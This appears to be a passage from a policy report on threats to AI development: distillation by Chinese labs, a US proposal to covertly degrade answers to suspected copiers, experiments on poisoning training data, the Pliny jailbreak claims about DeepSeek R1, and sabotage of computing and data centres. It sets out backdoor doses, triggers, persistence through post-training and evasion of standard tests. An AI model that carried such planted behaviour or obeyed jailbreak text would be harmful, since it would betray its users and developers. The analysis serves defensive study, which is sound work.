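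The agencies say DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by copying. The figure doesn't cover everything the company spent, but the agencies offer no estimate of their own.

The cleanest test of how much copying helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores don't help much. Chinese models do better at science and coding than at abstract puzzles, which could mean that they copied the useful skills or that their makers worked hardest on the skills that sell. Smaller controlled experiments would at least show how the gain from copying varies with the amount of copied data and the size of the model trained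 on it.

What happens next may provide a rougher test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If the "critical core" claim is right, Chinese models trained after that should fall behind, especially in the coding and tool use that the copiers targeted, and MiniMax should suffer more than DeepSeek. If Beren is right, the companies will mostly just pay more for data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that is worst for independent companies without their own sources of data. The result will take time to become clear, because copiers still have the answers they saved, can turn to other American models, and can learn from Chinese models already trained on some of the copied answers. Changes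 in chip supply could also hide or exaggerate the effect.

For now, Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving seems more believable than either extreme. Copying probably saves some Chinese companies a lot of money and time, but no one has proven that they depend on it.

### Altering the answers

The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that US companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copying becomes less rewarding. Possible changes include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct route to the answer, and variations in style, according to SecureWorld. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice applies to requests a company judges malicious with high confidence, and that the user shouldn't be told. A warning would let copiers detect the change and work around it, but the agencies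 want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

This seems like defence because the company changes only the answers its own computers send out, and a copier receives them only by asking. The company has no obligation to give competitors good training data, especially those using false accounts.

But much of the proposal also fits the definition of data poisoning. Giving a suspected copier a shorter answer might only be withholding a product, but choosing a correct answer because a student model will learn badly from it is meant to make someone else's model less capable. The company doesn't have to break into the training pipeline, because the copier brings the material in. This is poisoning used as a defence, and it is the mildest kind as long as the answers stay correct. Planting false answers would be ordinary sabotage of the student, and planting a hidden trigger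 would be subversion, but SecureWorld doesn't list either among the changes.

The US government's role is also more explicit than anything the agencies have shown about Beijing's. They accuse China's government of probably knowing about the copying, while they publicly recommend tampering with what Chinese models learn. Companies can decide whether to follow that recommendation. But if the NSA identified the accounts and a company then altered its answers to them, the US government would be knowingly supporting an operation against another country's training pipelines. That might be justified, but it would be a state operation, which the copying, on present evidence, is not.

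Innocent users have the most to lose from detection mistakes. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector catches 95% of copiers but also flags 1% of other accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 copiers and 999 innocent customers. If it flagged only one innocent customer in 10,000, it would flag about ten of them. The harm to innocent users therefore depends on how strictly companies interpret "suspected", and companies can't easily measure their error rate when the people affected don't know they have anything to complain about.

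The legitimate customers most likely to be mistaken for copiers are heavy users, such as a business processing thousands of documents or a researcher running a benchmark. Anthropic found that the resellers copiers use also carry unrelated requests, so altering the answers to every request from one network would affect people who only wanted a translation. A shallower answer might leave a legitimate customer with a bug in a program or a mistake in a contract. The agencies say that copiers already run quality checks to detect countermeasures, but an ordinary customer has no such checks and will probably conclude that the model isn't very good.

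Degraded material could also come back to the US. Inkling, an American model, learned partly from Kimi K2.5, so a fault that one American company passed to a future Kimi could reach another American company's model by a lawful route.

Closing an account is fairer to the customer than altering answers, because the customer knows that something has happened and can appeal, but a determined copier will open another account. A company that wants to alter answers anyway can limit the harm to legitimate customers by changing only the style or the route to a correct result, having a person review the decision, and ending the alteration after a fixed period unless new evidence turns up. It could also state in its terms that it may alter answers, which would reveal little to copiers now that the agencies have published the advice. Anthropic promised in February to make Claude's answers less useful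 to copiers "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". To check that promise, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate customers the company had mistaken for copiers and how much less data the copiers got.

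## Poisoning of training data

A company that spoils its answers to a suspected copier controls part of the copier's training text, but nobody has that kind of control over the public web. Developers collect far more text from the web than their staff could read, so even a state with no agent inside a rival's AI company could in principle change the company's next model by publishing text online and waiting for the company to collect it.

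An attacker needs a lot of text to make a model generally worse, but may need very little to teach it one hidden behavior. Most of the recent alarm comes from experiments on such behaviors.

### Making a model worse

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the damage done by model sabotage to the share of training text that an attacker corrupts. It measures damage by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 does as poorly as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If ε is the corrupted share, the damage is

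Δ(ε) = (perplexity with poison ÷ perplexity without) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are numbers fitted to experiments. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 10.5 is damage of 5%. If a were 1, an attacker who could place only a tenth as much text would do a tenth of the damage. If a were 0.5, the attacker would still do about a third of it. In practice the exponent changes with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single figure covers every model.

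Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned, and even a small share of a frontier dataset is an enormous amount of text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or roughly 75,000 novels. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary capability tests and performance monitoring to catch the damage, although the developer would still have lost the time and money spent on training.

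The two doubt that states will invest much in sabotaging models at their current capabilities. They reason that AI isn't yet essential to weapons development and that the US and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI. The second reason already seems outdated, because US agencies advised companies in September to give suspected Chinese copiers worse training material. This approach also avoids the problem of getting enough bad data into a training set, because a copier may take a large part of its post-training data from one American model.

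### Making a model serve someone else

Subversion can leave a model's general ability intact, so a good score on standard tests is little evidence that the model hasn't been subverted. Banerjee and Aarne rank the forms of subversion by how hard they are to carry out, and the harder forms are also harder to notice.

A model with an ideological bias, such as one favouring the Chinese Communist Party, will show it consistently, so evaluators can detect it by asking many politically sensitive questions. Removing the bias is harder, because developers can't easily trace it to particular documents and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Finding a bias also doesn't show who, if anyone, planted it. Newspapers, forums and official websites have slants of their own, and a careless selection of honest articles could produce the same result as a foreign operation.

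A backdoor is harder to notice because a tester who doesn't know the trigger signal is unlikely to find it by accident. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors feasible with existing techniques. One of their examples is a military drone that works properly until it detects a particular marking and then fails to engage the target.

Secret loyalties are the hardest to plant and probably the hardest to find, because the model would have to work out what would advance the attacker's interests in situations the attacker never foresaw. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, addresses the extreme case, in which loyal AI systems help someone seize power. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for such loyalties, but might develop them in the near future.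 They also suggest that text scattered across the web may be too imprecise a way to produce such a specific disposition. Better models won't necessarily remove that second obstacle, though the same poisoned data might have a more sophisticated effect on a more capable model.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on poisoning pre-training data assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of it. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply proportionally more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need proportionally more poisoned text for larger models. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

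The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain signal and to write normally otherwise.

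The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the signal, and by the end of training the rises exceeded 200. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the backdoor still worked on it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of each dataset gives the poisoned share:

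| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |
| Frontier model (untested) | 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% |

The last row is an extrapolation that nobody has tested, but it shows why the result worried people. If the required number of documents stays fixed, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide the same amount of poison. An attacker who needed 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens would have to supply about six million documents of that length. Random inspection wouldn't help the defender much. If the dataset held 10 billion documents and the developer's staff read a million of them, their chance of finding any of the 250 would be about 2.5%.

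Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the diluting effect of more clean text. The same pattern appeared when they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, this time teaching it to switch from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a signal was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

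Banerjee and Aarne cite this work as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. This claim goes a little beyond the main experiment, in which models of different sizes were about equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents.

### Do larger models learn bad habits faster?

Better evidence for their claim comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, who fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. The larger models therefore had no extra clean text to dilute the poisoned examples.

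The researchers tried three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and code that was safe in one situation and insecure in another. They measured how much more each model showed the bad behaviour after fine-tuning than before.

Larger models learned more of the harmful answers and political bias, and chance alone would produce trends that strong about 0.1% and 2.2% of the time, respectively. For the backdoored code the figure was 12.9%, above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for a trend is weakest for the behaviour that most resembles a covert state operation. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. The trend for code also becomes significant if Gemma 2 is excluded, but that result is less reliable because the exclusion would be made after seeing the data.

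Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's own service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the political bias almost completely. Most of the GPT models did not learn the coding backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest dose. OpenAI's moderation system blocked some of the fine-tuned models, and a state that poisoned someone else's training data might face similar checks.

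The lowest non-zero share of poisoned examples in this study was 0.5%, or 25 out of 5,000. That is about 3,000 times the poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a corrupt contractor who adds material to a small post-training dataset than to a government that publishes text on the web.

### Harder behaviours, and training that comes afterwards

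Models learn to produce gibberish easily, but this behaviour is not very useful for espionage. It also mixes the categories used in this report, since a hidden signal makes the model useless on demand. Anthropic says the experiment covered "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data, or whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a base model into a product. When they trained the language-switching model on more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

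In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run an attacker's program on the user's machine, which would be far more useful for spying than producing gibberish.

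The poisoning worked, and was more effective in larger models. Each test request was tried 32 times. With the more effective of two kinds of signal, the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other kind, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. None of the poisoned models issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and their general test scores stayed within a point of those of unpoisoned models.

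Allowing 32 attempts makes these figures look high. An agent with a 1% chance of misbehaving on each attempt would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a popular agent has many users and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a government looking for a way into any of a thousand companies, but a government that wanted to get into a particular machine at a particular moment would care much more about the chance on a single attempt.

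The dose matters even more. At 0.1%, the poison came to about half a million documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. When the team cut it to 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 0.8% at 50,000 documents. Each result came from a single run, and the higher rate at the lower dose suggests that chance played a large part. The team also tested the low doses only with the less effective signal. So the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to this attack, and nobody knows how many it would take. Because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

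In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that they would prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and safety examples, this fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model fine-tuned the same way. The smallest model kept about 40% of the poisoning effect after fine-tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%.

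The backdoor therefore grew stronger with model size, while most of the bias disappeared, especially in larger models. One possible reason is that a bias affects ordinary answers, which later training constantly reshapes, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during clean training and so is never corrected. Two studies of small models that used different methods are not enough to settle this. If the pattern holds for large models, though, planting propaganda in training data would be a poor use of effort, and backdoors would be both less visible and longer lasting.

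Graf and colleagues examined whether planted text would reach a training dataset, which the other experiments did not test. They simulated collection and filtering for one open dataset, without planting anything on real websites, and concluded that some planted text would get through. Large AI companies may use stricter filters. Models for less widely used languages appear more exposed, since an attacker could more easily supply a noticeable share of all the text in the language.

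These pre-training experiments all used small models, the largest with 13 billion weights, and no published test of pre-training poison appears to have used a larger one since. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but their evidence covers only models with up to 4 billion weights.

### DeepSeek R1

The best-known claim of successful poisoning outside the laboratory concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who specialises in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), publishes collections of them online. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) reported that R1 would drop its restrictions, even without web access, when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked the model to free itself. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's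 public files during training, and called it a real case of data poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne repeat this as fact, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model, and they cite the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening. But their only source is the blog post, which Pliny co-wrote and which appeared on the website of a company that sells AI security services.

It is quite believable that R1 was trained on Pliny's files, since developers do train on public code collections, the files had been available for months, and a model can hardly recognise a name it has never read. But R1's recognition of the name is weak evidence that the files caused it to comply with the request. The post reports no inspection of DeepSeek's training data, no confirmation from the company, and no comparison, such as giving R1 the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. A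 model with weak restrictions might have complied with any confident request to free itself. Even if R1 had read the files, it may have learned the general idea of jailbreaks from the thousands of other people who discuss them.

In a similar case around the same time, Pliny announced a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max that used text placed on the internet months earlier. Pliny said it worked through the model's search tool, and a security researcher interviewed by The Stack, a technology news site, classified it as prompt injection, though some observers called it poisoning too. The model had looked up the text while answering, so the jailbreak did not require any change to its weights. The case for poisoning in R1 therefore depends on the claim that the model had no web connection, which rests on the word of the people who made the discovery.

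DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders could test the case better. They could run the model on an isolated computer, compare its response to Pliny's name with its response to other names, and check whether it can recite passages from the files. Until someone reports such a test, the R1 case is a plausible anecdote about poisoning. Even if true, it would be a fairly mild case, since the user had to ask for the misbehaviour and no state was involved.

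### Have states done it?

No government, court or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state poisoned a frontier model. The closest evidence is that a frontier model was trained on text from state media.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, searched the Common Crawl archive for material from known influence operations and found a large amount, including about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the text almost word for word. It did the same with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

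This is stronger than the evidence about R1, because a model can't reproduce a long article by chance. But it shows only that the model had memorised the text. RT writes for human readers, and a developer who copies the whole web will copy RT too. A model that can reproduce an article may not repeat its claims when someone asks about Ukraine, and DFRLab did not test whether it does.

Inclusion in Common Crawl also didn't guarantee that a model would reproduce the material. A website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the researchers couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. They couldn't usefully test most of the Pravda material because it appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

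DFRLab nonetheless concludes that training data has "already been compromised", and cites the 250-document result as a reason to worry. The comparison is misleading because the poisoned documents in that experiment taught the model to respond with gibberish to an unusual signal that no other document in the dataset mentioned. Claims about Ukraine compete with a vast amount of other writing about Ukraine, so the number of propaganda pages doesn't show how much a model's answers will change. DFRLab also says that the only way to fix a poisoned model is to retrain it from scratch. The experiments suggest that this is wrong for at least some kinds of poison, since further training on clean data weakened Souly and colleagues' language switch and removed most of Graf and colleagues' bias.

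Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that nobody had yet established whether tampering with models is feasible in practice, and that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it. That still seems right for frontier models. Hu and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence by following a backdoor from poisoned text to a working agent, but they put the poison directly into the dataset and tested small models. No public experiment has followed poisoned text from a real website, through a leading company's private filters, to a change in a frontier model's behaviour.

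As with stolen weights, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has tried, because the victim of a working backdoor would have no reason to look for it.

Still, a government has good reasons to hesitate before poisoning the public web. It can't choose which developers collect the poisoned text, so it may corrupt models made by its allies or its own companies. It could warn its own companies what to filter out, but each warning makes the operation harder to keep secret. Months pass between publishing the text and the release of a model trained on it, so poisoning is poorly suited to a crisis. Banerjee and Aarne call the approach "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect.

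An insider avoids most of these problems. Someone with access to post-training data can choose the victim and see how the filters work. One person could also handle the amount of poisoned data involved, since the highest dose in Bowen and colleagues' experiments was 100 examples.

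## Sabotage of computing

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI can attack the computers instead of the training data. It can covertly corrupt the machines so that they produce wrong results while appearing to work normally, and the owner keeps paying for work that is partly or wholly worthless. It can also openly destroy the machines or the buildings that house them. The victim notices this immediately, but may take weeks to find out exactly what is broken.

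Far more is publicly known about the destruction of computing than about its covert corruption. In 2026 drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia, and governments claimed responsibility for some of the strikes. The best evidence on covert corruption comes from a program about twenty years old, apparently written to interfere with nuclear weapons research.

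### fast16

SentinelLabs, the research arm of the US security company SentinelOne, publicly described that program in April 2026. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the program's core parts date from 2005. fast16 spread among the Windows computers inside an organisation, looked for certain engineering software, and changed the results of its calculations. To an engineer, a simulation would have appeared to run normally, but its results would have been wrong.

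Engineers who distrust a result can repeat the calculation on a different computer. The makers of fast16 seem to have planned for that. As SentinelOne explains, infecting a whole facility made it likely that a second computer there would give the same wrong answer. An uninfected computer elsewhere would have exposed the error.

SentinelOne could not identify all the software that fast16 interfered with. Its three best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, and two programs for modelling buildings and water. *Fast16*, by the security company Symantec, confirms LS-DYNA as a target and adds AUTODYN, which does similar work. Symantec found that the tampering began only during full-scale simulations of explosions, and concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations. Car crash simulations run on an infected computer would apparently have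 given correct results.

Symantec also found code tailored to as many as ten versions of the two programs, which suggests that the attackers followed their victims' software updates for years. At one point the attackers added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had noticed strange results from the new version and gone back to the old one. Symantec presents this as anecdotal evidence. It thinks fast16 probably delayed the building of a bomb, but it infers this from what the code could do, and neither company names a victim.

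Neither company names the country behind fast16. A government is by far the most likely author, because the work required detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons as well as of software. The best clue to which government is in material from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. It included a list of programs the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had entered, which helped them avoid clashes with other countries' operations. The entry for fast16 read, "Nothing to see here – carry on".

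So the NSA knew about fast16 and didn't want its staff to worry about it. That is consistent with either an American program or an ally's. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin" and says the attackers used it against Iran. His post relies on news coverage and gives no further evidence.

The evidence that Iran was the victim is circumstantial but fairly strong. SentinelOne notes that public reporting on Iran's suspected weapons research mentions LS-DYNA. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, and it described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. Nobody has shown that fast16 was the reason, and a secret programme under heavy international pressure could have left calculations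 incomplete for many other reasons.

Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, came later and went further by breaking equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced those 1,000 or so within months. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, while Symantec says about two years. They probably date Stuxnet from different events, since researchers discovered it in 2010 but Symantec traces its first activity to about 2007.

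### From bomb simulations to training runs

SentinelOne describes fast16 as a forerunner of sabotage against very expensive computing of national importance, such as advanced physics, cryptography and nuclear research. AI training isn't one of its examples but fits the description, and it consists almost entirely of arithmetic, in quantities that nobody could check by hand.

AI developers have a big advantage over nuclear bomb designers because they can test what they are making. Bomb designers have to trust simulations until their country is ready to explode a device. During training, AI developers can keep checking how well a model predicts text and compare the results with forecasts based on smaller models. Severe corruption would probably show up quickly, and the staff could then return to a copy saved before it began.

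Mild corruption might have no effect, because training tolerates a lot of imprecision. Engineers deliberately round the numbers to save time and memory, and random errors largely cancel out over many steps. A saboteur would need errors that consistently made the model worse, but only by an amount that its developers would blame on a disappointing design. That range is narrow and could shift with every new model. AI companies also rewrite their own training software constantly. fast16's makers had to keep adapting their code even though their targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, were commercial products that changed less often.

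Accidental hardware faults give a saboteur some cover. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models said the company expected silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives a wrong answer without warning, to affect training every week or two. A developer who finds a strange result will therefore tend to suspect a bad chip. But large developers have built tools to find bad chips because of this problem, and some of those tools should also catch deliberate errors.

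Developers can also afford to check AI training on clean computers, a method that would have exposed fast16. Repeating an entire frontier run would double the cost, but a developer can repeat a random sample of its steps. If a saboteur has corrupted 1% of the steps and the developer recomputes 500, the chance of including at least one corrupted step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In a run of a million steps, that is one step in every 2,000. The check fails if the saboteur has also reached the machines used for it. It can also miss errors smaller than the normal rounding differences between healthy machines, though errors that small are less likely to matter.

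In at least one publicly known case, an insider sabotaged AI training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company rejected reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a government was involved.

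A state operation of this kind would be much harder to learn about. Symantec says it doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists. Someone uploaded part of the 2005 version to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly ten years before SentinelOne explained it, and almost no antivirus product flagged the file in that time. As with theft and poisoning, the lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no such operation has happened.

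### Suspicion of the chips themselves

A government wouldn't have to break into a data centre whose chips arrived already compromised. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the US chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to gain access or control from outside) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and had only just agreed to let them resume.

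The regulator pointed to calls from US lawmakers for advanced chips to carry tracking features. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also covered kill switches and spyware.

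China's accusation against Nvidia remains unproven. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence, and a proposal to put tracking into future chips doesn't show that existing ones have it. Beijing also stood to gain from the accusation, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But customers can't easily verify Nvidia's denial, because they have no practical way to inspect all of the tens of billions of transistors in a modern AI chip.

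The dispute was about tracking and remote shutdown, which differ considerably from fast16's covert falsification of results. Using a remote shutdown even once would reveal the operation. Even if no backdoor exists, suspicion of one can slow AI development if it leads companies to buy less capable chips.

### Strikes in the Gulf and Ukraine

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In September the company said it could not restore the data and computing resources held only at two of the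 three sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still access.

The loss was therefore temporary for customers with a copy elsewhere, as it would be for an AI developer with a spare copy of its weights and enough chips. These were general cloud facilities, and there are no public reports that any AI training run ended there. The strikes may have affected AI more by changing what companies decide to build next. The Stargate UAE project, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus, was reportedly under review by September, and the cost of insuring data centres in the region has risen.

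Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. On 25 September it hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre belonging to the company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike shut down a data centre run by another company, Cosmonova, and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that 100,000 households had their internet disrupted, and that the 25 September attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven.

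On 27 September Russia's Defence Ministry claimed strikes on two more Kyiv data centres, operated by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar. It said they had supplied fast internet to Ukrainian forces, who would now undergo a "digital detox", as quoted in Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that Moscow was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because the war was going badly at the front, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a commercial data centre can serve soldiers, banks and television stations at once. Sauer's *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine’s digital economy* (2026) reported that Kyiv feared for the networks behind banks, payments and public services.

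By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Neither side presented this campaign as an attack on AI.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine began hitting Russian data centres that same day. Over eleven days it struck three owned by Yandex, one owned by Sberbank (Russia's largest bank) and one serving the social network VKontakte, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's two leading AI developers. The companies said little about the damage, and much of the press coverage was inference.

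| Date | Site and owner | Reported or acknowledged | Inferred or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown; nobody hurt | Smoke damage to two supercomputers, which Yandex later denied |
| 9 October | Kaluga, Yandex | Several sections of the centre completely disabled | Total damage |
| 11 October | Vladimir, Yandex | Operations stopped | Smoke damage to a third supercomputer, also denied |
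| 14 October | Balakovo, Sberbank | Sberbank acknowledged the attack and said its services were running normally | Damage to the unfinished building, judged from photographs |
| 18 October | St Petersburg, used by VKontakte | Strike on the centre | Extent of the damage |

The main loss for AI was three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which Yandex uses to train its models. All three were at sites that Ukraine hit. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), published on 15 October, stated that the machines were out of service indefinitely. It cited four specialists who were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. They thought that cleaning the machines could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

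On 26 October Yandex contradicted them, saying that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them to new sites and was setting them up there, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). They were not yet working, and the company said they still had to be "brought back online", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

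All three supercomputers were out of use on 26 October, more than two weeks after the strikes, and the permanent destruction of their chips is unconfirmed. Yandex has a motive to play down its losses, to reassure investors and to deny Ukraine a success, but the specialists were estimating what smoke could have done to the equipment. Yandex was probably telling the truth if the machines return to full service before long, but the specialists' account will be much more plausible if they stay offline well into 2027.

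Most of the experts in the Associated Press story expected the wider repairs to take months, if not years. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a source in the Russian technology industry who said replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo was still under construction when it was struck. Its builders had expected to finish it in early 2027, and it was to hold about 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). A strike on an unfinished data centre can delay future models but not interrupt current ones, which helps explain why Sberbank's services continued. The regional governor said the attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings.

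The Yandex strikes immediately affected ordinary people. The company's email, payment, file storage and taxi services failed or became unreliable, and some customers couldn't access their money. "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food," one wrote. Users also reported trouble with services that depended on Yandex, including glucose monitors for people with diabetes and the website of St Petersburg's airport, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food. Some Russian arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings.

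Ukraine limited the effect of Russia's strikes by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries. Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia, which prevented Yandex from doing the same.

President Volodymyr Zelensky described the attacks as a response in kind to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he told journalists on 8 October. He later said that social media had become less hateful because fewer Russian bots were active, but others soon disputed that. The idea that Kyiv was trying to hold back Russian AI came from the press. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, described the strikes as "appearing to target" Russia's AI plans and also reported Ukraine's explanation.

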